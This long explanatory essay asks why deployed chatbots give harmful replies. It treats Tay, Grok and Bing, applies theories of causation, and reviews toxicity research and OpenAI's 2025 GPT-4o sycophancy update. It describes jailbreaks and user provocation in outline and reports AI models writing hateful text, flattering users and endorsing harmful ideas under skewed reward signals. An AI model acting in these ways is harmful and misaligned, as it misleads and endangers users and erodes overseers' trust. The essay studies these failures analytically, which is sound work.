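# Why deployed chatbots produce harmful output: technical failure, user manipulation and socio-technical explanations

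## How a chatbot's reply is produced, and three explanations of harmful ones

Public chatbots sometimes produce hateful, threatening or dangerous replies, and people disagree about the cause. On July 8, 2025, a user of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which 20th-century figure would best deal with a supposed problem of "anti-white" activism. Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question," CBS News reported. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts." xAI then blamed "deprecated code" (old code due for removal) in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Members of Congress blamed gaps in the company's development and review process in their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

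The three answers belong to three kinds of explanation. In the first, technical failure, the harmful output comes from a fault in the model or the software around it. In the second, user manipulation, it comes from people who deliberately steer the system towards it. In the third, the socio-technical explanation, it comes from the way the technology, its users, its maker's decisions and the setting of its release interact. Because these explanations locate the cause in different parts of the system, the parts are described first.

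### From training to publication

A present-day chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that predicts which word is likely to come next in a text. It learns to do this in pretraining, from a very large collection of writing. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, gives the example that a model learns that "jelly" is more likely than "shoelace" to follow "peanut butter and." A model can learn in the same way that a slur is likely to come next in certain sentences. Google filters its training text to remove material likely to lead to replies that break its policies. xAI trained Grok partly on posts from X, and Czopek (2025), in *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes experts who think this material contributed to its hate speech. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E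 Conversational AI*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that even models trained on text with no toxic material can produce toxic text in answer to particular prompts, though they do so less often unprompted.

Post-training then shapes how the model answers. At Google it has two main steps. Engineers first train the model on carefully selected examples of excellent answers. Next, people rate responses against one another, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the chatbot's model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot's model is therefore trained to give the answers people prefer, which are usually but not necessarily safe, since a rater may simply like being agreed with. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after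 the initial training.

Once training ends, the company steers the model mostly with text. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that covers instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. Changing the system prompt is quick and easy, and it affects every conversation at once. Shortly before Grok praised Hitler, xAI had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect," as Czopek notes. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told her that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond.

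Many chatbots also fetch posts, web pages or earlier messages and add them to what the model reads before replying. Google says this can introduce errors if the search query is bad, or if the model misreads the results or uses them badly in its answer. The text Grok retrieves includes posts by strangers on X, and xAI said the code it blamed in July 2025 had made the chatbot susceptible to those posts, including extremist ones.

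The model then receives the user's message together with the system prompt, the retrieved text and the conversation so far, all of which influence the reply. Most messages are ordinary questions, but some are jailbreaks, messages written to make a model break its own rules. The length of the conversation also affects the reply. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, its account of the first week of its Bing chatbot in February 2023, that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the system repetitive or let users provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone."

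The model then generates the reply one word (or fragment of a word) at a time, and each new word becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Gemini drafts several versions of a reply. A separate check, called an output filter, compares each draft with Google's policies and can block it before anyone sees it. The software then ranks the remaining drafts and displays the best. Google concedes that inappropriate replies sometimes get through. xAI announced on the evening of July 8 that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X," which suggests that any check in place that morning was too weak.

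The last step is publication, which varies by product. A reply in a private chat reaches one person, who may be in distress, with nobody else in the conversation to object. Grok's replies on X are public posts, which anyone can copy, mock, or reply to with a request for something worse.

### Why the same message can get different replies

A user who repeats a question word for word may get a different answer, because the software draws each next word from the likely ones instead of always taking the likeliest. This is called sampling. Google explains that a model that always picked the most probable word would give less creative responses, so developers let it sometimes complete "peanut butter and" with "banana."

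A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. The model gives every candidate word a score, s, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p(word) = exp(s/T) ÷ the sum of exp(s/T) over all candidate words

Suppose only two words could open a reply to a dangerous request, "Sorry" with a score of 2 and "Sure" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, "Sorry" has a probability of about 88% and "Sure" about 12%. At 0.5 the split is about 98% to 2%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "Sorry" approaches 100%. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so randomly drawing "Sure" first can lead the chatbot to comply with a request it would usually refuse.

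In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this happens by putting 876 harmful requests to four small open models, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (the starting numbers for the draw). Larsen had another AI model label each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share that changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature 1. These figures should be read cautiously because instability varied by category and the models were much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the most unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm crossed the threshold for instability. Even so, a screenshot of a harmful reply shows that a system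 can produce it but is little evidence of how often it does, and a harmless answer on a second try does not prove the screenshot false. Sampling also does not fully explain any harmful reply, because the draw can only select among words to which training and the preceding text have already given some probability.

### Tay and the bots before language models

The best-known early case is Tay, a different kind of chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter (now X) in March 2016. Tay imitated the casual speech of young Americans and learned from the people who wrote to it. Some users asked it to repeat their words, but Tay also wrote offensive tweets of its own, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016). Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw at the time.

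Tay could thus use what some users said to it in its replies to others. A present-day language model normally stays fixed between rounds of training, so a hostile message directly affects only the rest of that conversation. But companies may include chats in later training (Google lets users opt out of this), and the software may retrieve what people have posted. Retrieval is fast, and it exposes a chatbot like Grok to what strangers write, to some extent as Tay was.

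### What counts as harmful output

Harmful output is a reply that is hateful, threatening, sexually abusive, or dangerous to the user or to someone else. A wrong answer about mixing painkillers and alcohol counts because it could kill someone, but a wrong figure for a baseball player's salary does not. The definition does not depend on cause or intent, so it is compatible with all three explanations. Dinan and colleagues use a broader definition that includes giving offense and gradually reinforcing stereotypes, and they stress that ideas of safe language vary between cultures and people. One of their examples is a chatbot that announced the death of Santa Claus, which is harmless unless the listener is a child.

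Whether a reply is harmful can depend on what came before it. "I agree with you!" is harmless on its own but hateful as a reply to a hateful remark. Dinan and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the Instigator (Tay) effect, the system generates the harmful content itself, as when Tay tweeted that feminists "should all burn in hell." In the Yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect, named after a 1960s program that answered users by rephrasing their own sentences, the system goes along with harmful content that the user has introduced. When a tester told Zo, a later Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo replied "Heck women:(". They also describe an Impostor effect, in which the system gives unsafe advice in situations that call for an expert.

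The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Cleaner data and better modeling can reduce instigation, but to stop agreeing with a bigot, the system must detect that the user has said something bigoted. In one experiment that the paper cites, a model trained on filtered data produced less offensive output but still responded inappropriately to abuse. Real cases can involve both problems. Tay only partly fits the effect named after it, because many people had it repeat their own words. Grok's user asked a leading question, but the mention of Hitler came from Grok.

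### The three explanations

The technical-failure explanation, usually advanced by engineers and companies, attributes harmful replies to the software and holds that stopping them requires repairing it. Suppose a chatbot behaves acceptably for months, begins producing harmful replies within hours of a software change, and stops when engineers remove the change, with the same users and managers throughout. xAI, as quoted by KOST 103.5 in *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), traced the root cause to an update that was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model." Researchers often place the fault in the model itself, which learns derogatory associations from its training data and can amplify them. The difference matters to the maker because removing a bad update ends the problem, whereas a defect in the model is present in every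 conversation.

The user manipulation explanation holds that harmful replies would not exist without users who work to get them. Any public chatbot will meet people who want it to say something vile. They can try any number of wordings and publish the worst result, and no test before release can anticipate them all. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into "recommending a second Holocaust." IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reports that in August 2026 users got it to post offensive text by having it repeat their own profiles. Companies tend to offer this explanation early. Microsoft did so within days of Tay's release, in a statement quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. OpenAI made a related argument in court when it was sued over the 2025 shooting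 at Florida State University. It answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This is not strictly a claim of manipulation, but it also attributes the harm more to the user.

Critics of the companies and some researchers reply with a socio-technical explanation. They argue that hostile users and faulty updates are both foreseeable, and that a chatbot's maker decides how much damage they can do. xAI chose to train Grok partly on X posts, to welcome politically incorrect claims, to let strangers' posts into the chatbot's input and to publish its answers at once. Perhaps none of these choices would have produced praise of Hitler on its own, but together, with an audience that included neo-Nazis, they made something like it likely, and repairing one piece of code leaves the other choices in place.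 The members of Congress who wrote to Musk raised part of this explanation when they asked what tests xAI runs before an update and whether those tests had given any warning. Plaintiffs raise another part, commercial motives, and a suit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that OpenAI puts engagement ahead of safety.

Courts have to decide who is liable for harmful output, not which explanation of it is most complete. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that US courts have rejected the use of Section 230 for chatbots. That law protects websites from liability for what their users post, so rejecting its use here makes it harder for a company to treat a chatbot's words as somebody else's.

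The incidents below come up repeatedly in debates about what causes harmful output. The fourth column gives the company's first public explanation or, for the Florida shooting, its defense in court. The Bing entry draws on a report by GeekWire.

| Date | System | What it said or did | First official explanation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Tay (Microsoft) | Posted racist and other offensive tweets | "Coordinated effort by some users" to abuse its commenting skills | eWeek |
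| February 2023 | Bing chat (Microsoft) | Left a *New York Times* columnist too unsettled to sleep | Long sessions can confuse the model, and users can provoke it | GeekWire |
| April 2025 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Encouraged the Florida State University shooting, a lawsuit alleges | OpenAI could not have known the gunman's plans | Law360 |
| May 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Raised "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated topics | "Unauthorized modification" of the system prompt | Czopek |
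| May 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Doubted that the Nazis killed six million Jews | "Unauthorized modification" | U.S. Senate |
| July 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | "Too compliant to user prompts" (Musk) | CBS News |

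## What it takes to explain a harmful reply

Most of the official explanations in the table above could be true without settling the dispute, because a harmful reply usually has several causes. A chatbot may write a hateful sentence only because a user sent a hostile message and the system prompt was careless, and neither would have had much effect on a model that had never learned any slurs. Philosophers of causation have developed ways to decide what counts as a cause of a single event, and have explained why people who agree on the facts still name different causes.

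### The but-for test and where it fails

Under the but-for test, the standard legal test for causation, A is a cause of B if B would not have happened but for A. To apply it to a chatbot, we ask whether the harmful reply would still have appeared if the suspected cause were removed and everything else stayed the same. For instance, xAI's account of the July 2025 incident implies that Grok would not have praised Hitler that day without the faulty update.

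The test allows for more than one cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a forest fire that needs both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. Taking away either one prevents the fire, so both are causes. Likewise, if a hateful reply needed both a weak system prompt and a provoking message, "the user caused it" and "the system prompt caused it" are both true.

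The test fails when each cause would have been enough by itself. If either the lightning or the match would have burned the whole forest, removing one changes nothing, so by this test neither is a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of two huntsmen who independently shoot the same person at the same moment. Each can point out that the victim would have died anyway. A company and a user could each make the same excuse if the system prompt told a chatbot to insult people and the user also sent a jailbreak strong enough to get insults under any system prompt.

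The test also fails in cases of what philosophers call preemption, where one cause prevents another from producing the same effect. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, but Suzy still broke it.

### How Halpern and Pearl repair the test

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the idea behind the but-for test but apply it under adjusted circumstances. They describe a situation with variables (whether Suzy throws, whether the bottle shatters) and give each variable an equation that shows how it depends on the others. Anyone can then change one variable and calculate what would have followed. In Halpern's 2015 version, which is the simplest, an event is an "actual cause" of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

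1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Without the event, the outcome would not have happened, provided that some set of other facts (possibly none) stayed as they actually were.
3. No part of the event is superfluous. Otherwise "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" would count as a cause of a fire.

The second condition does most of the work. The equations for the bottle are:

- The bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits it or Billy's rock hits it.
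- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle would shatter without it whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

An invented chatbot case works the same way. A man wants a hateful post from a chatbot and has a jailbreak ready that would succeed under any system prompt. His harmless opening question gets a hateful reply because the system prompt is faulty, so he never sends the jailbreak. Without the faulty prompt, he would have sent it and got what he wanted, so under the but-for test the prompt is not a cause. But if we hold fixed that he never sent the jailbreak, then without the faulty prompt there is no hateful reply. The prompt is therefore an actual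 cause, and the unsent jailbreak is not. A company may well be right that determined users would have got something vile out of its chatbot anyway, but its own fault is still a cause of what the chatbot wrote.

The versions of the definition differ when both causes were active and each was sufficient. In the earlier versions, the lightning and the match are each a cause. In the 2015 version, the two together are the cause and each is part of it. Halpern thinks this is arguably an advantage, because it distinguishes a fire that needed both from a fire that needed only one. Under any of the versions, neither the company nor the user in the insult example can use the other as an excuse. Many legal theorists reach a similar result with the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient.

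The account's treatment of chance is one of two features that matter for chatbots. Halpern and Pearl's equations are deterministic, but their background variables settle whatever would otherwise be uncertain, and these can include the starting number for a chatbot's random draw. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) also cites Beckers's recent extension of the account to models in which the same conditions can lead to different outcomes.

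Every verdict also depends on which variables somebody chose to include in the causal model. Halpern and Pearl accept this. They think it is right to argue about which model best represents the world, and note that people do so in court all the time. If a model of a hateful reply includes only the user's messages and the system prompt as variables, it cannot identify the company's decision to publish replies without review as a cause. That decision is part of the background, like dry wood in a forest fire. Much of the disagreement between technical and socio-technical explanations is about which of a company's decisions to treat as background.

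### "Why this rather than that?"

Even with a good definition of cause, any reply has many causes, and people rarely want to know all of them. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton discusses a famine in India that a peasant blames on drought and a World Health Organization official blames on the government's failure to store food. Lipton argues that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than another, while the lack of reserves explains why it struck India rather than countries that had stored food.

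Lipton calls the alternative in such a question the foil, and the answer is a contrastive explanation. It has to cite a cause that is present in the history of the event and has no counterpart in the history of the foil. The drought cannot explain why India starved and a neighbor did not if the neighbor had a drought too.

If we ask why a reply was hateful rather than polite, the answer may be that the user spent ten messages pushing for it. But to explain why the chatbot wrote hateful replies this week rather than last, we need to find something that changed between the two weeks, such as a new system prompt. If users pushed just as hard last week, their pushing does not explain the change, even though it helped to cause many of the replies. The training text does not explain it either, because it was the same in both weeks, but it may well explain why this chatbot wrote such things and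 a competitor's did not.

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which combines Lipton's idea with Halpern and Pearl's equations, separates questions about a hypothetical foil from questions that compare two actual situations. To explain why a chatbot gave a harmful reply rather than a polite one, somebody has to reconstruct how the polite reply would have come about. A comparison with last week's replies can probably draw on the company's records. But Lipton admits that two situations usually differ in several ways, and that his account does not yet cover differences that work together or against each other. For example, an update may go live on the day an election brings a crowd of angry users.

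### Why people single out one cause

People also speak of "the cause" without a foil in mind. When an arsonist burns down a house, the fire also depends on oxygen, but people call the arsonist the cause. Philosophers call this causal selection, and the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave an influential account of it. On their view, a necessary condition counts as a cause if it is a voluntary human act or is abnormal from the inquirer's point of view, and if no later act or abnormal event replaces it as the cause. For example, if one person drops a cigarette in dry bracken and a stranger then pours petrol on the dying flames, the stranger caused the forest fire. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) sets out and criticizes this account. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for both of Hart and Honoré's main principles,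 abnormality and choice.

This seems to favor the user manipulation explanation, because provocation is a voluntary act that comes after everything the company did. But Hart and Honoré make an exception for opportunities that people are known to exploit. Someone who leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York is still a cause of its loss, even though a thief took it. Lipton goes further and counts earlier carelessness as a cause whenever it made the harm significantly more likely, unless the wrongdoer would almost certainly have found another way. (He would therefore disagree with Halpern about the man with the unsent jailbreak. Halpern's definition is better for identifying what produced a particular reply, and Lipton's for identifying what raised the risk of one.) Under either exception, blaming users does not clear a company that released a chatbot to people it knew would provoke it, unless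 its own choices made little difference to the result.

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, connect causal selection to norms in general. In an experiment they discuss, participants read about a receptionist whose pens administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Both acts contributed equally. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), participants gave an average of 5.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem, while other participants gave 2.8 to the same statement about the assistant. Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation is that when something abnormal happens, people imagine what would have happened if things had been normal, but they seldom imagine an abnormal event in place of a normal one. "Normal" here covers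 what usually happens, what the rules require and how a device should work.

A harmful reply can involve several broken norms. An engineer sees software that malfunctioned, and a company's lawyer sees a user who broke the terms of service. A critic may think the company was wrong to skip tests. All three can accept the same causal model and still disagree about "the cause," because they disagree about what should have happened.

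Hitchcock and Knobe think the habit is useful because it usually points to what people should change. *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose* objects that this does not explain why people call Suzy's throw a cause and not Billy's. Anyone who wanted to save the bottle would have had no more reason to stop Suzy than Billy. Samland and Waldmann describe a different explanation of the experiments, in which participants may take the question of who caused something to mean who is accountable for it. If so, some apparent disagreements about why a chatbot misbehaved are disagreements about who should answer for it.

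### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations a week, and users try to provoke it in 10,000 of them. The company then replaces the system prompt, while users behave exactly as before.

| Conversations | Number per week | Hateful replies, old prompt | Hateful replies, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 99 (0.01%) | 1,980 (0.2%) |
| Provoking | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 2,000 (20%) |
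| All | 1,000,000 | 199 | 3,980 |

About half of the 3,980 hateful replies followed provocation, so in one sense users are half the problem. Under either prompt, a provoking conversation is 100 times as likely as an ordinary one to produce a hateful reply, so provocation explains why hateful replies appeared in these conversations rather than in others. But the new prompt explains why there are 20 times as many hateful replies this week as last. Provocation can't explain that increase, because it also preceded about half of the hateful replies under the old prompt.

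Restoring the old prompt would prevent 95% of the hateful replies, bringing the total back to 199. Ending all provocation would prevent only about half, because if every provoking user behaved like an ordinary one, 0.2% of 1,000,000 conversations, or 2,000, would still produce a hateful reply. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because many of the replies depend on both causes. With neither the new prompt nor any provocation, there would be 100 hateful replies. Provocation alone adds 99 and the new prompt alone adds 1,900. Combining them adds another 1,881, which cannot be divided arithmetically between the users and the company.

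The figures also bear on single replies. Halpern and Pearl mention work by Tian and Pearl on estimating, from data, the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a given cause. Assume that neither the new prompt nor provocation ever prevents a hateful reply that would otherwise have appeared. Then, for a hateful reply in a provoking conversation, the probabilities are:

needed the new prompt: (20% − 1%) ÷ 20% = 95%

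needed the provocation: (20% − 0.2%) ÷ 20% = 99%

At least 94% of these replies therefore needed both the prompt and the user's actions. In those cases, a user who blames the prompt and a company that blames the user are each naming one of two necessary causes.

The socio-technical explanation also covers why the company released the new prompt. A trial of 10,000 ordinary conversations would have produced about 20 hateful replies, compared with one under the old prompt. If the company did not run such a trial, or ran one and released the prompt anyway, that decision also helps to explain the 3,980, although it does not appear in the table.

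### Cause, responsibility and accountability

Someone can cause a harmful reply without being to blame for it. A child who sets off a hateful answer by pasting in a paragraph for homework help is a cause of that answer in every sense discussed so far. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) ties moral responsibility, in the sense of deserving blame, to control, which requires that a person know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives.

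Someone can be accountable for an outcome, with a duty to answer for it and put it right, without being to blame for it or even having caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, and owners are liable for harm done by dangerous dogs, because the law makes them bear the risk. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) observes that developers, deployers, users and platforms may all contribute to what an AI system does, which makes it hard to settle who is accountable. Air Canada, for example, denied liability when its chatbot gave a passenger incorrect information.

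Matthias argues that when a learning machine causes harm, sometimes nobody had enough control over it to be justly held responsible. He calls this growing class of cases the responsibility gap. In one of his examples, an elevator system that learns traffic patterns in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The operator did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the behavior because the system had changed its own settings while in use. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the harm they do.

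Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, takes the opposite view. He agrees that AI poses a serious challenge here, but sees an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. Chatbots partly support this view. The company in the worked example could not have predicted which conversation would turn hateful, but it could have measured how many would. Matthias anticipates this reply and rejects it because a statistic cannot guarantee against a particular error. That is true, but a brewer who sells beer knowing that one bottle in 500 will explode cannot escape blame by saying that nobody could tell which. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* notes that lack of control normally excuses people only if they were not negligent. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising their dangers. His gap is therefore narrower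 than it first appears, and probably covers only harms that careful testing would have missed. It is also narrower for chatbots than for his elevators, because most current models do not keep learning while in use.

### Evidence that can tell the explanations apart

The most direct evidence comes from replaying the exchange with one element changed. Lipton remarks that the ideal experiment would compare an instance with itself, in a world where the effect did not occur. This is impossible for a famine, but engineers can come close with software by giving the same model the same conversation with the old system prompt, without the retrieved posts, or with the user's provoking message reworded. If the hateful reply disappears only when they restore the old prompt, that favors a technical failure. If it disappears when they reword the message under either prompt, the user's wording mattered.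 It may well disappear in both tests, as it usually would in the worked example, in which case both were causes.

Because a chatbot's replies vary by chance, rerunning an exchange once proves little. If the exchange has a 20% chance of producing a hateful reply, 14 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the chance is 0.2%, reaching the same 95% takes about 1,500 attempts.

Comparing rates before and after an update can explain why harmful replies rose this week rather than last only if the users stayed the same. Suppose that in the worked example the company never changes the prompt, but news coverage raises the number of provoking conversations from 10,000 to 50,000 out of the same million. Hateful replies would triple, from 199 to 595, without any faulty update. Counting ordinary and provoking conversations separately would distinguish the two causes, because a bad update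 raises the rate within each group, whereas an influx of hostile users changes the size of the groups.

Neither method can detect a cause that never varies. If a company has always published its chatbot's replies without review, that policy will be the same in every replay and every week, however much harm it does. Testing the policy requires comparing settings, such as the same model in a private app and on a public social network, or two companies' chatbots that face similar users. Socio-technical explanations rely heavily on such comparisons, which are the hardest to interpret because the settings differ in many ways at once. The best test would be for a company to vary one policy at random among its users, although it could not ethically withhold a safeguard it already knows to be necessary.

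Outsiders can seldom explain a harmful reply well. They usually have a screenshot of the user's message and the reply, but often not the earlier conversation. They may not know the system prompt or what the software retrieved. After a company withdraws a faulty version, nobody else can replay the exchange on it. Outsiders also lack the total number of conversations, so they cannot tell whether a hundred screenshots reflect a rate of one in a thousand or one in ten million. The company holds most of these records and has the most to gain from publishing them selectively.

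## Technical failure in training

Outsiders rarely see a company's records, but they can train and test their own language models. Their experiments cover three ways training could lead to harmful output. A model may learn hateful text in pretraining, post-training may reward it for pleasing users, and a small amount of bad material late in training may change how it behaves on unrelated subjects.

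### Whether a model that repeats hateful text is broken

A product is defective when it departs from a specification, a statement of what it is supposed to do. Whether a model that reproduces hateful text from its training data is defective therefore depends on which specification people hold it to.

A model that produces slurs is working correctly by the standard of pretraining, and no bug in the training code causes the slurs. Some of the writing it learned to predict is hateful, and it would predict that writing less well if it gave slurs no probability.

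The same model is defective when judged as a product. Companies offer chatbots to the public as helpful assistants, not as imitations of the internet, and some publish rules for their chatbots' behavior, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. A hateful reply breaks those rules even if it accurately reflects the training data.

The product's specification is the better standard for judging a deployed chatbot, because it describes what the company has led users to expect. But checking whether training did what its designers set it to do helps find the cause of a failure. If it did, the fault is in what they chose to teach the model, and fixing it means changing the data or the goal. The product standard also depends on what the company is willing to write down. A company that promises little, or asks for provocative answers as xAI did with Grok, has fewer defects by its own standard, but its chatbot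 is no safer as a result.

### Hateful text in the pretraining data

For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had five language models continue the first halves. They counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective API, a Google tool, estimated at least a 50% probability that it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

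About 77,000 of the openings were not toxic. With 25 attempts at each, the models wrote at least one toxic continuation for 44% to 60% of them, depending on the model. For toxic openings, the range was 82% to 90%. If every opening carries the same risk, a rate of 50% over 25 attempts corresponds to about 2.7% of single attempts. That is low, but a public chatbot makes far more than 25 attempts a day. The models could also produce toxic text with no opening at all, usually within 100 attempts.

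To find out whether the data were responsible, the researchers further trained one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-2, on web documents that were either all non-toxic or all toxic. They also tried blocking a list of swearwords and slurs. The table gives the share of cases in which each version wrote something toxic at least once in 25 attempts.

| Version of GPT-2 | No opening | Non-toxic opening | Toxic opening |
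|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Further training on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| Original with blocked words | 27% | 43% | 81% |

Some changes to the training data raised the rate of toxic output and others lowered it, which is good evidence that training text is a cause. Blocking specific words barely helped, probably because a sentence can be toxic without containing any of them. However, Perspective API, the tool used to measure toxicity, overestimates it in text that mentions minorities, such as "I'm a gay man," and its scores for 100 passages by GPT-2 correlated only moderately (0.65) with the researchers' own judgments.

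Those models only continued text, but in *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) tested two small chatbots that held conversations. They used comments from Reddit and from the politics board of 4chan, a forum known for hateful posts. When one chatbot, BlenderBot-small, answered the 4chan comments, 8.4% of its replies were toxic. It gave toxic replies to 11.3% of toxic comments and 7.3% of non-toxic ones. Because most of the comments were non-toxic, 62% of its toxic replies were to non-toxic comments. For the other chatbot, the share was 38%. Toxic replies to non-toxic comments were much rarer on Reddit, making up 0.45% to 1.46% of all exchanges.

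A chatbot can therefore produce abusive replies even when the user has not been abusive. But "non-toxic" here means only that a comment received a low score from Perspective API. Many of the comments that triggered abusive replies were about race, gender or politics, and a human reader might well have found some of them hostile.

Chatbots that have gone through modern post-training behave much better in ordinary use. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, collected 400 answers to eight open-ended questions from an unmodified Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and an AI judge classed none of them as harmful. Tests designed to expose bad behavior still give higher figures. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compiled 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehavior,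 including abuse, discrimination, deception and made-up facts. The recent Qwen3.8-27B misbehaved at a rate of 13.5%, but this figure combines hateful replies with ordinary errors, so it is a poor measure of hateful replies alone.

Some prejudice survives post-training in a less visible form. In *From Myth to Model*, Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead had GPT-4 Turbo list 126 typically Jewish and 126 non-Jewish American names and write a short biography for each. According to Jeffay (2026), in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*, they then removed the names and every reference to religion and asked a different AI model to rate the characters. It rated those who originally had Jewish names as more competent, privileged and dominant, but less warm and likeable. When asked which fictional characters fit each profile, the AI named Hannibal Lecter and Michael Corleone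 for the Jewish profile and Charlie Brown and Marge Simpson for the non-Jewish one. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes* reports that the pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral.

None of these biographies is harmful output, but they show that old associations remain in the model, where a particular prompt could bring them out. The findings call for caution because the instructions told the model to imagine itself as a novelist who is good at matching names to character traits, which invites stereotypes. The study also examined the models' output but not their training data, so the link to training text is a plausible inference.

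### Rewarding replies that please users

Post-training can make dangerous replies more likely if it rewards the wrong thing. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI explained what happened briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

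The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it also endorsed harmful ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

In post-training, OpenAI scores replies with several weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

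An invented example shows how this can happen. A man writes that he has stopped taking his medication and feels wonderful. A careful reply, which urges him to call his doctor, scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on expected thumbs-up. A reply that congratulates him scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight w and the thumbs signal has the rest, then

total reward = w × main score + (1 − w) × thumbs score

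When w is 1, the careful reply scores 0.8 and the congratulatory reply scores 0.5. Lowering w to 0.6 puts the congratulatory reply ahead, 0.66 to 0.60. The ranking reverses once w falls below two thirds, even though each reply's scores on the two signals stay the same.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its standard behavior tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, as would be expected if it flattered them. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off," but OpenAI released it anyway.

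The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

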